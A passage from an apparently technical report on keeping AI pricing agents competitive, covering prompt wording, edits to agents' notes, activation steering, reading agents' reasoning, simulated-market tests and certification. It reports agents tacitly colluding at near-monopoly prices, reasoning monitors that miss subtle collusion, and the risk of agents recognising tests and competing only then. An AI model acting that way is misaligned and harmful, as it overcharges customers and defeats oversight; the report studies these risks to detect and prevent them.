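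An error in the benchmark can cause the safeguard to penalize a firm that is already competing. Suppose the firm calibrates the expected-damages formula to $\mu = 0.25$ when the true value is 0.35. Two firms charging the true Nash price of 1.61 would then lose nearly 4 percent of their measured profit to the penalty, and their agents would learn to charge less than the competitive price. Raising the tolerated index from 0.2 to 0.35 would remove most of that false penalty, but it would also tolerate larger real overcharges.

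## Instructing language-model agents and reading their reasoning

A firm that uses a language model as its pricing agent can tell it in plain words to compete, and can check the reasoning the model writes before it sets a price for signs that it isn't competing. Q-learning offers neither option. Instructions change prices, but the same instruction can lower one model's prices and raise another's. Reading the reasoning catches some problems, although an agent can describe its reasons accurately and still charge close to the monopoly price.

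### Two wordings of one task

The instruction texts that Fish and colleagues gave to GPT-4, which they call P1 and P2, differ by only a few lines. Both tell the agent that its top priority is to maximise the user's profit in the long run, and both ask it to explore many pricing strategies. They then diverge:

- P1 repeats the goal and adds that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability".
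- P2 permits risky or aggressive prices for gathering data and mentions that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". It also asks the agent to settle on a strategy only once it is confident that the strategy is the most profitable one.

The P1 wording brought GPT-4's profits close to the monopoly level. The milder P2 wording still left GPT-4's prices above the Nash level, but DeepSeek-V3.1 priced slightly below that level under the same wording. In Garra's seven runs at the usual price scale, DeepSeek-V3.1 charged 1.40 on average, a price index of −0.17. When two firms both charge 1.40, each earns about 15 percent less than it would at the Nash price.

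Nothing in P1 would worry a lawyer. A reviewer who searched both texts for the word "competitor" would find it only in P2, which led to lower prices. Many managers would write something like P1 without hesitation, since it only asks the agent not to harm profits.

P2 reminds agents that lower prices sell more, which P1 agents already knew. When the economists asked P1 agents whether undercutting a competitor typically increases sales, they consistently answered yes. The wording of P2 therefore seems to have changed which considerations the agents acted on. Because P2 differs from P1 in several ways, the experiment can't show whether the remark about undercutting, the permission to take risks or the advice to wait changed their behavior.

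### Planting sentences in an agent's notes

Fish and colleagues collected 88,419 sentences of plans from the agents' notes and found that P1 agents wrote relatively more about keeping prices in a profitable range, while P2 agents wrote more about undercutting and exploring. To find out whether such sentences affect prices or merely accompany them, the economists changed the notes and watched what happened:

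1. They chose three sentences by P1 agents about avoiding a price war, such as advice against drastic price drops.
2. They went back to periods 2 to 13 of each of the 42 original runs and restored the agent's situation at that moment.
3. They replaced the agent's plans with one of the three sentences and erased its other notes.
4. They asked the model for a price and compared it with the price from the original run.

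Over 3,024 such trials, the planted worry raised the price by an average of 0.039, or about 0.09 on the price index. In another 4,032 trials, four sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038.

| Planted sentence | Change in price under P1 | Change in price under P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.050 | −0.025 |

The economists erased the other notes in both tests. That could have shifted prices too, but it can't explain why they moved in opposite directions, so the gap of almost 0.08 between the two results must come from the sentences themselves.

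The price-war worry had a weaker effect on P1 agents than on P2 agents. Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that P1 already inclines agents to avoid price wars, even when their notes don't mention one. The undercutting sentences, by contrast, had a weaker effect on P2 agents.

A firm could apply this finding by deleting worries about price wars from its agent's notes or adding a line about undercutting. This would probably lower prices only slightly. Even the largest reduction in the table, 0.050, is only about a ninth of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices, and the trials measured single decisions early in a run.

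The effect may not carry over to other models either. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, one prompt included the hint that cooperating with a competitor is often important for profit and that undercutting could start a pricing war. A small DeepSeek model charged 1.66 on average with this hint and 1.67 without it.

### Telling the agent not to collude

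An explicit prohibition seems the natural remedy and is very easy to add. Three studies tested a prohibition or a warning in the standard duopoly, and the resulting prices ranged from just above cost to just below the monopoly price.

| Study and model | Added instruction | Price without | Price with | Price index with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keppo and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | Avoid collusion | 2.31 | 1.04 | −0.95 |
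| Same, but one agent cannot see the rival's prices | Avoid collusion | 2.09 | 1.44 | −0.06 |
| Position paper, small DeepSeek model | Avoid intentional and tacit collusion | 1.67 | 1.90 | 0.94 |
| Position paper, GPT-5.4 | Avoid intentional and tacit collusion | 1.55 | 1.47 | 0.00 |
| Garra, DeepSeek-V3.1 under P1 | A regulator monitors this market | 1.73 | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| Garra, DeepSeek-V3.1 under P2 | A regulator monitors this market | 1.40 | 1.45 | −0.04 |

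With the instruction, the GPT-5-mini agents set an average price of 1.04 and gave up about nine tenths of the Nash profit, as the short-sighted GPT-5-mini pairs had done. Competition does not require prices this low, and no firm would keep such an agent for long. The same instruction brought prices near the Nash level only when one agent couldn't see its rival's prices. Each of these averages comes from only five runs.

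The effect of an instruction clearly depends on the model. The position paper tested the same sentence on two models, and their prices moved in opposite directions. The smaller model, a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, seems to follow unusual instructions poorly. It charged 1.84 when told to maximise demand, more than when told to maximise profit. Its average price rose to 2.07 when the researchers added an encyclopaedia's description of how cartels work to the prohibition. GPT-5.4 priced at 1.474 with the plain prohibition, and neither the cartel description nor a warning about catastrophic penalties made any difference.

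The effect of wording is harder to isolate. "Avoid collusion" names an offence without specifying what to charge. An agent that doesn't know the demand formula has to guess which prices would look collusive, and the GPT-5-mini agents may have chosen the safest option, a price barely above cost. Garra's warning is more specific: "Sustained supra-competitive pricing patterns may trigger intervention or penalties." It lowered prices under P1 and slightly raised them under P2, moving both towards the Nash price. A firm would want that effect from an instruction, but each condition had only seven runs, and six of the seven under P1 still ended above the Nash price. The payoff penalty in the same study lowered prices further.

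Other warnings had uneven effects. The position paper's small model charged 1.62 when told that the government was monitoring its behaviour, a drop within the margin of error. It charged 1.72 when told that the government was monitoring its thoughts, and 1.57 when told both. The wording of the warnings does not obviously explain that order.

The experiments also had different starting conditions. Every run in the position paper began with a round of prices within 0.05 of the Nash price, and the agents could see that round in their market history. GPT-5.4's average of 1.474 under the prohibition is therefore roughly where it started. The agent may have worked out a competitive price, or it may have kept its price near the starting level because any increase might look like collusion. The difference would matter to a firm as soon as its costs changed.

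### Why profit alone is a poor yardstick

Under the prohibition, the small DeepSeek model's price index more than doubled, from 0.43 to 0.94. Its profit index fell from 0.442 to 0.188, which on its own would suggest that the prohibition helped. As with GPT-5.2, the gap between the two indexes suggests that some prices went well past the monopoly price and drove away customers.

Both buyers and sellers were worse off. Average sales per firm fell by a fifth, from 43.5 to 34.8 units, and average profit fell by about 11 percent. The price rise is large compared with the uncertainty in the averages, but the fall in profit is less certain because the runs differed so much.

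The studies also average over different numbers of periods. Garra uses the last 50 of 300 periods, while the position paper uses all 300, including the early ones when prices were close to the competitive starting price, so its averages could understate how far prices eventually rose. A firm that compares instructions on its own agent should start each test at the same prices, average over the same periods, and look at prices, profits and their spread together.

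An instruction may still be worth including if it passes such a comparison. It should describe the pricing task, because a bare prohibition leaves the agent to work out what is allowed. For example, it could ask for the price that earns the most this period given what the competitor is likely to charge. This suggestion is only partly tested. The short-horizon prompts that Keppo and colleagues used come closest and worked well with the DeepSeek model but not with GPT-5-mini. The firm can also mention its own reviews of the agent's prices instead of making an untrue statement about a regulator, but none of the three studies tried that wording.

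The firm should keep the instruction and the model version together as one tested product. A supplier that replaces the model has in effect replaced the safeguard, even if the prompt stays the same. More fundamentally, Keppo and colleagues note that firms may have no incentive to include such instructions and outsiders may be unable to verify them.

### Steering the model's internal activity

In the position paper, changing the small DeepSeek model's internal activity worked better than changing its instructions. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to these activations while the model writes, without changing its trained weights.

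The researchers built the vector from the agents' own pricing decisions:

1. They ran ten duopolies of 300 periods with the ordinary instruction to maximise profit.
2. They returned to each period and simulated ten continuations of ten periods each, to estimate how that period's decisions affected later profits.
3. They selected the 50 periods that did most to move the market towards competition and the 50 that did most to move it the other way, leaving out the first two rounds.
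4. They fed the agents' reasoning from these periods back through the model, recorded the activations at each layer, and averaged them over the reasoning text.
5. They took the difference between the two groups' averages and scaled it to length 1.

With the difference taken in the direction of competition, the steered activations at a layer are

$$h' = h + m\,v, \qquad v = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{competitive}} - \bar{h}_{\text{high-price}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{competitive}} - \bar{h}_{\text{high-price}} \rVert}$$

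where $h$ is the model's original list of 3,584 numbers, $v$ the steering vector and $m$ the strength. The program adds the vector each time the model writes a new word fragment, but not while it reads the prompt. The researchers had the best results at layer 18 of 28, about two thirds of the way through the model. At layer 26, the strength of the steering had almost no relation to prices.

| Steering strength | Average price | Profit index |
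|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.669 | 0.442 |
| 15 | 1.529 | 0.162 |
| 35 | 1.506 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 1.494 | 0.013 |

At a steering strength of 50, both price and profit were close to their Nash values, so steering did not simply make the agent price badly. By contrast, the prohibition and the cartel description had raised the same model's prices while lowering its profit. But the steered runs began near the Nash price, so the table can't show whether a steered agent would lower its price from a high starting point or find a new competitive price after costs change.

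The researchers then checked whether the method works outside the market in which they built the vector. When they raised the unit cost from 1 to 3.20, both price and profit still followed the steering strength closely. At a unit cost of 10, profit still followed it closely, but the link with price was no longer statistically significant. In that last test, the Nash price was 10.49 and the monopoly price was 14.59. Changing only the currency would give 14.73 and 19.25, so the test apparently changed the market as well as the units.

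They also used the same reasoning examples to build new vectors for five models of the Qwen3 family. At full steering strength, average prices ranged from 1.48 to 1.58 and the profit index from −0.007 to 0.062. Prices changed with the steering strength in all but the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters. The examples therefore seem reusable, although each model needs its own vector.

Steering requires access to the model's weights and activations. A firm can steer an open-weight model that it runs on its own machines, but it can't steer a commercial model that it uses through an ordinary interface unless the supplier offers steering as a service. Building the examples also takes a lot of work. The procedure above needs a demand model and simulates about 300,000 periods, with two agents writing out their reasoning in each.

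A steering vector that is too strong can damage a model's general ability and make its text incoherent, according to the position paper. A firm would have to check that the steered agent still responds sensibly to costs, stock and demand. It should also expect a weaker effect if it steers only its own agent. When one of two agents was steered, prices and profits still varied with the steering strength, but when one of three was steered, there was no statistically significant link.

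### Signs of high prices in the reasoning

The planting experiment shows that what an agent writes can affect its prices, so the text is worth reading, and it sometimes gives an early warning. In one run by Keppo and colleagues, a larger DeepSeek model competing with a smaller one had written about the danger of price wars by period 3, and it returned to the subject 97 times before period 345. The two prices did not meet the researchers' test for stability until period 445, so someone reading the text could have raised the alarm long before then.

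Agents can also warn of price wars in a competitive market. When Keppo and colleagues put five agents in one market, one wrote that undercutting could lead to an unsustainable price war, but average prices were only 3 percent above the Nash level.

Counting such phrases is no better as a measure. Fish and colleagues found 239 sentences that mention a price war in 42 runs of GPT-4, about one for every hundred pricing decisions. Garra found 1,610 such sentences with DeepSeek-V3.1, which charged lower prices. An alarm threshold set on one of these models would not work for the other.

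A fall in the count can also mislead when the number of runs differs. The count fell from 1,610 such sentences to 503 under Garra's monitoring warning, but the warning was tested in 14 runs, while the main experiment without it had 42. If the 1,610 sentences come from all 42 runs, the average fell only from 38 per run to 36, so the agents' reasoning may have changed much less than the totals suggest.

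Asking the agent directly is even less reliable. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion if it helped set prices, and it said it would not. But GPT-4, the model behind that answer, had charged well above the Nash price in their experiment. The answer may be sincere if the model associates collusion with secret deals between sellers, but it would not help a merchant predict the agent's prices.

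A firm with thousands of products would need to automate the reading, and a second language model can do it. In the position paper, a model rated each agent's reasoning from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of collusion. The average rating was 3.4 with the ordinary prompt, 3.8 with only a hint about cooperation and price wars, and 6.4 with an outright instruction to collude. The model could therefore detect the outright instruction, but it barely distinguished the hint from the ordinary prompt, under which prices were already too high.

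### Accurate reasoning at high prices

*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tests whether the problem lies in dishonest or confused reasoning. If so, a firm could rely on the text once it had confirmed that the text was accurate. The study used nine language models in the standard duopoly and compared the causes that agents gave for their prices with the causes visible in the market data.

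To find the stated causes, the researchers had another language model read the reasoning from all 300 periods and list every causal claim, such as that the competitor's price affects the agent's sales. They kept the claims that appeared in at least five periods. To find the observed causes, they tested for Granger causality, which means that past values of one variable help to predict another. For example, they tested whether the competitor's recent prices improve a forecast of the agent's next price. They used a second statistical method to add links that this test might miss.

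Each set of causes forms a graph with arrows between variables. For a fair comparison, Lee and Park kept only the four variables that all the models discussed: the agent's own price, its competitor's price, its own sales and its own profit. Their score combines the share of links that the two graphs have in common, $J$, with the share of common links whose arrows point the same way, $\phi$. The published formula also subtracts for links found in only one graph, but it simplifies to

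$$C = \frac{J}{2} + \frac{\phi}{3} + \frac{1}{6}$$

Identical graphs score 1, but graphs with nothing in common still score 0.17. Two graphs can therefore differ greatly and get a middling score. For example, graphs that share only 36 percent of their links can score 0.68.

| Model | Profit index | Match between stated and observed causes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.978 | 0.678 |
| GPT-5 | 0.561 | 0.937 |
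| Mistral 7B | 0.181 | 0.892 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.887 | 0.681 |

A firm could not use the match score to tell which agents charge too much. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between profit and match was −0.30, which is not statistically significant, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. GPT-5 had the best match but still earned well above the Nash profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma 9B had almost the same score, although one earned nearly the monopoly profit and the other less than the Nash profit.

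Lee and Park also compared the intent expressed in agents' reasoning with the prices they set. They used keywords to classify the reasoning in each period as competitive, cooperative or neutral, and classified prices by whether they were below, above or close to the competitor's previous price. The gap was smallest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose reasoning expressed cooperative intent and whose prices matched it, so someone reading the text could have spotted the problem. The open-weight models never used cooperative language, but one of them, Mistral 7B, still earned slightly more than the Nash profit.

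With three firms in the market, Lee and Park compared the rivals an agent mentioned with the rivals whose prices helped to predict the agent's own price. The two again matched best for GPT-5, but profits were still above the Nash level.

Both comparisons are weaker in markets where prices have settled. Statistical tests of cause need prices that move, so if two agents hold steady near the monopoly price, the tests may find few links even when the agents describe their reasons correctly. This could explain part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's low score. Similarly, the measure of intent classifies an agent that matches its competitor's price of 1.925 as neutral, not cooperative. These problems make it harder to tell which models reason inaccurately, but they don't affect the finding for GPT-5, whose reasoning matched the data closely while its profits were too high.

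Conversely, the position paper found that an agent's pricing behaviour can change without its reasoning text showing it. Even if a firm reads the text carefully and finds nothing wrong, the agent's prices may not be competitive.

### What reading is still good for

The firm should use an agent's written reasoning to detect problems, not to rule them out. If an agent writes that it is holding its price to avoid a price war, or that it will punish a competitor's cut, the firm should check the agent's prices. If the agent writes nothing like this, the firm should still carry out its usual price checks. Lee and Park likewise recommend that firms also audit actual prices and test how the agent responds to hypothetical moves by competitors.

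Reading an agent's reasoning is most useful after a price check has found something odd. If the agent's price has crept up for a month, its notes may show that it misread a rise in sales, copied an old plan from period to period, or mistook a price limit for a target. Each problem needs a different fix, and the price record alone might not show which one occurred.

The firm can then test the explanation with the method Fish and colleagues used. It recreates a past day's situation, removes or replaces the suspicious sentence in the agent's notes, and asks the agent for a new price. Because the model's answers vary, the firm should repeat this many times and also rerun the unchanged notes to see how much prices vary on their own. If the edit hardly changes the prices, the sentence probably wasn't the cause. The test doesn't require a demand model or access to the model's weights, and customers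 never see the trial prices.

Reading the agent's reasoning also helps to catch tampering and careless edits. An employee or a supplier's update might add a line to the prompt about keeping the market stable. The rating experiment suggests that a language model would detect the effects of a blunt instruction to collude but could miss those of a subtle one, so the firm should compare the prompt itself with the approved version after every change.

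An agent's reasoning can run to thousands of tokens per price, too much for anyone to read in full. For routine use, a firm can have a language model screen all of it and pass a small sample to a person, including some texts the model did not flag, because otherwise no one will discover what the screen misses.

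## Testing an agent before it sets real prices

A firm can let its agent trade in a simulated market before it sets a real price. The firm wrote the demand formula for that market, so it can calculate the Nash price exactly. It can also do things that would be costly or impossible with real customers, such as forcing a rival to cut its price. A full test programme has seven steps:

1. Build a simulated market from the firm's own sales data.
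2. Train the agent in it, or give a language model its final prompt.
3. Freeze the agent, so that nothing in the tests changes how it prices.
4. Run it against many different rivals.
5. Force price cuts and price rises, and record the responses.
6. Calculate the most profitable alternative to what the agent did.
7. Release the agent, change it or reject it.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso carried out most of these steps on 1,024 pairs of Q-learners from the standard duopoly. Their results show that a firm could easily misread any one test.

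### The simulated market

Seemingly minor details of a simulation can change its result. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso raised the number of permitted prices from 15 to 200 while keeping the price range and training time fixed. The average price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23, perhaps partly because each agent got less practice at each pair of prices. A test on a coarse price grid may therefore not show how an agent will behave once it can price to the cent.

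The competitive benchmark must also fit the market being tested, including its number of sellers. Keppo and colleagues report that four patient language-model agents charged 1.63 and five charged 1.51, which they describe as 11 and 3 percent above the competitive price. Both percentages are measured against 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. If demand kept its usual settings, the Nash price is 1.33 with four sellers and 1.31 with five, so the agents charged about 23 and 15 percent above the competitive price.

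Firms don't know their true demand formulas, so they should test the agent in several simulated versions of the market, with different costs, opening prices and degrees of customer loyalty. The agent is competing if its price moves with the Nash price from one version to the next, rather than staying at 1.47.

The firm should also check that the agent can set prices competently. Keppo and colleagues gave their DeepSeek model the demand formula, and its prices came within 5 percent of the theoretical ones. When they hid the formula and made the agent the only seller in a market, its price came within 1 percent of the monopoly price. If an agent fails such checks, its high prices may come from poor arithmetic.

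### Frozen agents and strangers

To freeze a Q-learner, the firm stops updating its Q-table and switches off random exploration. For a language model, the firm fixes the model version, prompt and sampling settings, and clears the agent's notes between runs. The model's answers still vary, so the firm has to repeat every test.

Freezing matters most when the agent competes with a rival it did not train with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso randomly matched frozen agents from different training runs, the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which corresponds to an average price of about 1.53. The index fell just as far when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

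Other studies agree. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, found that the profit index dropped by 72 percent on average when agents that had stopped learning met rivals with different costs from those in training. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, rematched 500 pairs and saw the profit index fall from 0.65 to 0.14. High prices among these Q-learners therefore depend on which agents trained together, and a firm that stops such an agent from learning before release would probably not see the training prices again. If the agent keeps learning, it can return to high prices with a new partner.

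Eschenbaum and colleagues found an important exception when they trained agents that saw only their own last price. In markets with higher costs, these agents learned to charge high prices and kept doing so against agents they hadn't trained with. Hiding rivals' prices as a safeguard can therefore produce an agent that keeps charging high prices in its next market.

A low average price between agents that did not train together does not prove that an agent competes well, either. In the rematched pairs, prices jumped between the lowest permitted price and a wide band above it, so the average was near the Nash price without being typical of either. Testing agents against rivals that follow simple scripts makes such problems easier to see. Against a rival that always charged the monopoly price, the trained agents had a price index of 0.22. The most profitable response was a price of 1.66, an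 index of about 0.41, so the agents were charging too little and giving up profit.

### Forced cuts and forced rises

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the forced-cut test of 2020, with a similar result. When they made one agent cut its price for a single period, the rival lowered its own price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, by 0.30 on average. Prices then returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006 pairs. Three further results make it doubtful that the rival was retaliating, although its response looks like retaliation.

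When the researchers forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival again dropped its price, to about 1.51, in 960 pairs. This drop was probably not a punishment, because the first agent's increase helps the rival.

The recovery also provides little evidence of its cause. In 914 pairs, all 225 possible starting points led to the same final price or cycle, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices in 70 percent of trials, compared with 99 percent for trained pairs.

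Finally, the researchers programmed a rival that starts at a high price and switches to the Nash price forever once the agent undercuts it. Within four periods, 77 percent of the agents had undercut it. A frozen agent cannot learn this rival's rule, but the result shows that most agents had not learned to be generally cautious about starting price wars.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that there is no punishment mechanism, but their point about recovery is weaker than it seems because real punishment can produce the same pattern. Eschenbaum and Meylahn studied a version of the duopoly with only three permitted prices, which let them list all 101 equilibria. In the 25 where the monopoly price prevails, prices return to it from every starting point. Most paths back pass through a single pair of prices, typically a low pair that punishes the firm that cut its price.

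One proposed test measures bottlenecks in how two pricing agents respond to each other. An auditor records the prices that both frozen agents would set in response to every possible price pair, draws an arrow from each pair to the next, and counts how many routes pass through the same price pair. Across 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents, this count had a correlation of 0.67 with the profit index.

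The bottleneck test doesn't need a demand model or a Nash price, but it has no pass mark and misses strategies that punish forever. It also requires both agents' replies. An authority could demand these, but a firm has only the replies from its own agent and its simulated rivals.

### The most profitable alternative

Whether the rival's response really protects high prices depends on what the agent could earn by doing something else. Against a frozen rival, a program can calculate this exactly. Let $s$ be last period's pair of prices and $b(s)$ the rival's reply to it. The most the agent can earn from then on is

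$$V(s) = \max_p \big[\,\pi(p, b(s)) + \delta\, V(p, b(s))\,\big]$$

because charging $p$ now makes $(p, b(s))$ the next starting point. The program sets all values to zero and repeats the calculation for all 225 pairs until the values stop changing. It then compares the result with what the agent earns by carrying on as before.

On average, cutting the price for a single period raised an agent's profit by 0.035 immediately but lowered it by 0.208 later, and the cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. But the best plan raised an agent's profit by 17.5 percent on average, which at a common price of 1.78 would be an increase from about 0.32 to 0.38 per period. All but 124 of the 2,048 agents had a better plan available.

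The two findings are compatible because the rival's response makes a naive price cut unprofitable, but there are better plans that the agents never discovered. Some of the 17.5 percent gain may reflect unfinished training, since the gain was 10.4 percent in five pairs that were trained, as in the 2020 experiments, until their strategies were stable.

The figure measures the profit a firm's agent is missing, so the firm has good reason to calculate it. But the best plan may not lower prices for customers, because it may work by exploiting the rival's predictable replies, and a real rival would not stay predictable for long.

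The firm can't do this calculation for a language model facing another language model, because each reply depends on chance and a long history. It can instead simulate several alternatives, such as a lasting cut of 5 percent, and see whether any earns more. The firm should also be careful about applying results from Q-learning tables to other learning agents. Unlike Q-learners, the neural-network agents in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* began to raise prices as soon as they were allowed to.

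### Why copies make poor test rivals

The cheapest way to test an agent is to run it against copies of itself, but *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) shows that this can be misleading. Four firms competed in a market with the usual demand formula, a Nash price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The agents used the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning set to a minimum: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods, and the results below come from the last 50 periods of each run.

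| Agents in the market | Average price | Price index | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 1.33 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | 1.78 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 1.01 | 0.35 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
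| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

A firm that tested DeepSeek only against copies of itself would see a modest profit index of 0.24. When the DeepSeek firms competed with two Gemini agents, their index was 0.87. A firm that tested GPT against copies of itself would not be misled if it also checked the price index.

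Much of the difference comes from the opening prices. Every Gemini agent started at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Both lowered their prices for about 30 periods and then almost stopped changing them, so markets with Gemini tended to settle higher. After period 30, Gemini responded to a new undercut with its own price cut only 22 percent of the time, and Claude only 18 percent. High prices therefore lasted with little retaliation. However, Lee counted any undercut of a cent or more, so some may have been too small to be worth responding to.

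The agent that pushed prices up did not collect most of the profit. When Gemini was paired with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79, and Gemini's profit index was only 0.59. Across all the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than any model it was paired with, Claude earned more than Gemini and GPT, and Gemini earned more than GPT. So a firm with ordinary profits may own the agent that raised everyone's prices.

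Mixing models is not a safeguard in itself. The average profit index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the market with one of each model had a clear drop. In the two-model markets, mixing raised the index in some and lowered it in others, and none of these effects is statistically significant after Lee's correction for the number of comparisons.

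Keppo and colleagues also found that prices depend on how the competing agents differ. A large DeepSeek model and a smaller one settled at a price of 1.78, almost as high as the price reached by two copies of the large model. When the large model competed against a frozen Q-learner, the lower of the two final prices was 1.51. A useful panel of test rivals would include copies of the agent, other providers' models, older pricing software and scripted sellers.

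### From results to a decision

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| High prices with the training partner, near Nash with strangers | The pair adapted to each other | Release only frozen, after checking single runs for erratic prices |
| High prices with copies and strangers | The agent brings high prices with it | Reject, or change the objective or prompt |
| High prices, and a better plan exists | Missed price cuts | Give the agent estimates of what untried prices would earn |
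| High prices, no better plan, and rivals' cuts provoke deep cuts | Retaliation | Shorten the horizon or penalise retaliation |
| Low profit, prices above the monopoly price | Poor pricing | Fix the agent before any further test |

The firm should set its limits before it sees the results, and run enough tests to support them. If an agent passes $n$ independent runs without a failure, the firm can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below roughly $3/n$. After 20 runs without a failure, the firm can rule out only rates above about 14 percent, and after 60, rates above about 5 percent. The time needed for testing varies widely. Keppo and colleagues needed 2,235 hours of computing for 100 runs with a reasoning model, whereas Lee completed 220 shorter runs with small models in under six hours.

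### A proposal for certification

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that reasoning agents should have to pass behavioural tests before they make market decisions. It leaves the full design to others but sets out four principles:

- The test markets stay off the public internet and change often, so that nobody can tune a model to them.
- The agent passes on its actual prices and profits, whatever its reasoning says. It must avoid excess profit and also price close to the Nash level.
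- It faces varied rivals, including copies of itself and agents known to charge high or competitive prices.
- The certificate covers one fixed prompt template. Extra instructions, further training or changes to the model's internal activity void it.

A certificate could cover one product in one region or a model across many uses. The position paper doesn't set a numerical pass mark or name an organization to run the tests. It puts the burden of proof on firms and suggests that a regulator or third party could build and audit the steering that makes a model compete.

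A firm that certifies its own agent has difficulty using a hidden test, because it knows what is in the test it wrote. It can approximate one by having one team tune the agent while another keeps the final test markets secret. If the agent fails in one of those markets and the first team adjusts it, the second team should replace that market.

An agent might also recognise the test and compete only while it lasts. The position paper compares this to the Volkswagen cars that passed emissions tests in the laboratory and polluted on the road. It suggests looking for signs of test recognition in the model's internal activity, which requires access to that activity. Even without that access, a firm can avoid the standard duopoly's usual numbers, which a recent model may have seen in published papers, and format the test data like live data.

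### Do simulated markets predict real ones?

The most serious objection discussed in the position paper is that high prices may result from laboratory conditions. Real markets have uncertain demand, unequal costs, new competitors and managers who worry about reputation. An agent that repeatedly maximises profit in a small closed market may behave differently in a real one.

The paper argues that this objection would discredit every simulation, and that nobody can measure excess profit directly in a real market because the demand formula is unknown. It adds that real markets have predictable seasons and stable sets of competitors, which should make high prices easier to sustain. With random demand shocks of up to 50 percent, the profit index was 0.46, compared with 0.44 without them.

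The first reply explains why simulations are hard to replace, but gives no reason to think they predict well. The claim that real markets favour high prices is also incomplete. Many real markets have more than two sellers, and in the paper's three-firm market the profit index was only 0.15.

Evidence from outside these simulations is mixed. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little sign that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) finds only limited evidence that prices rose in a laboratory experiment when people could hand pricing to an algorithm capable of collusion. But the higher margins at German petrol stations suggest that pricing algorithms can raise prices in real markets. A firm should therefore trust a comparison of two agents across the same simulated markets more than the exact price either agent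 charges there.

The other objections concern whether the state should require certification:

- People may lawfully match each other's prices, so software should be free to do so too. The position paper answers that the law tolerates this because people find it hard to sustain, which may not be true of agents.
- Existing law can adapt. The reply is that courts look for evidence of intent, and agents may leave none.
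- Technical fixes and competition between suppliers will solve the problem. The paper expects firms to prefer whichever agent earns more, and points out that its small DeepSeek model charged high prices despite a ban on collusion, although GPT-5.4 did not.

### What a pass is worth

Passing the test shows only that this version of the agent, with this prompt and these data, priced near the Nash level against these rivals in these markets. It doesn't show that the firm has no unlawful agreement with a competitor.

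These tests would also miss some coordinated pricing. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) constructs cases in which each firm's prices look competitive on their own, but the firms profit because their prices move together. Tests based on regret did not detect this coordination either. Across 20 language models, agents moved together more when they shared a base model. The firm's panel should therefore include rivals built on the same base model as its own agent, and the tests should check how closely prices move together as well as how high they are.

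A pass no longer counts once the agent is retrained, its model is updated, its prompt is edited or it gets a new data source. Model updates can be hard to notice when a provider hosts the model. Lee ran the Gemini and GPT market in two batches on consecutive days with identical settings, and the profit index was 0.05 in the first and 0.65 in the second. The difference may have been chance, but Lee could not rule out that a provider had changed a model overnight.

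A firm can ask its provider for a fixed model version. It can also run the agent on the same market histories every day and repeat the full tests if the agent's answers shift by more than their usual variation. An agent that learns from live sales changes even without an update, so its test results apply only to the version tested. The firm can turn off learning before release, or let the agent keep learning and test frozen copies at regular intervals.

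## Auditing prices while the agent runs

Once an agent sets real prices, nobody knows the demand formula, so the firm can't calculate the Nash price as it could in a simulation. But it can use its records of prices, sales and unit costs to check whether prices follow costs, whether the agent's behaviour changed at some point, and whether a different price would have earned more. The first two checks are easy to run but can only raise suspicion. The third gives stronger evidence but requires the agent to vary its prices at random.

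### Screens that need only prices and costs

The simplest screen is the margin between price and unit cost. The level of the margin is hard to interpret because the Nash margin depends on how easily customers switch. Changes are more informative, so if the margin rises gradually while costs and competitors stay the same, the firm should find out why.

A better test is how much of a cost saving the agent passes on to customers. Suppose both firms' unit costs in the standard duopoly fall from 1.00 to 0.90. The Nash price falls from 1.473 to 1.381, which passes on 92 percent of the saving. The monopoly price falls from 1.925 to 1.899, which passes on only 26 percent. A firm can measure its own share without knowing either benchmark price, although the gap between the competitive and monopoly shares depends on the shape of demand. The firm also needs to know whether its rivals' costs fell. If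 only its own cost falls and the rival's price stays at 1.473, the firm's best price is about 1.42, so even a competitive seller passes on only about half of the saving.

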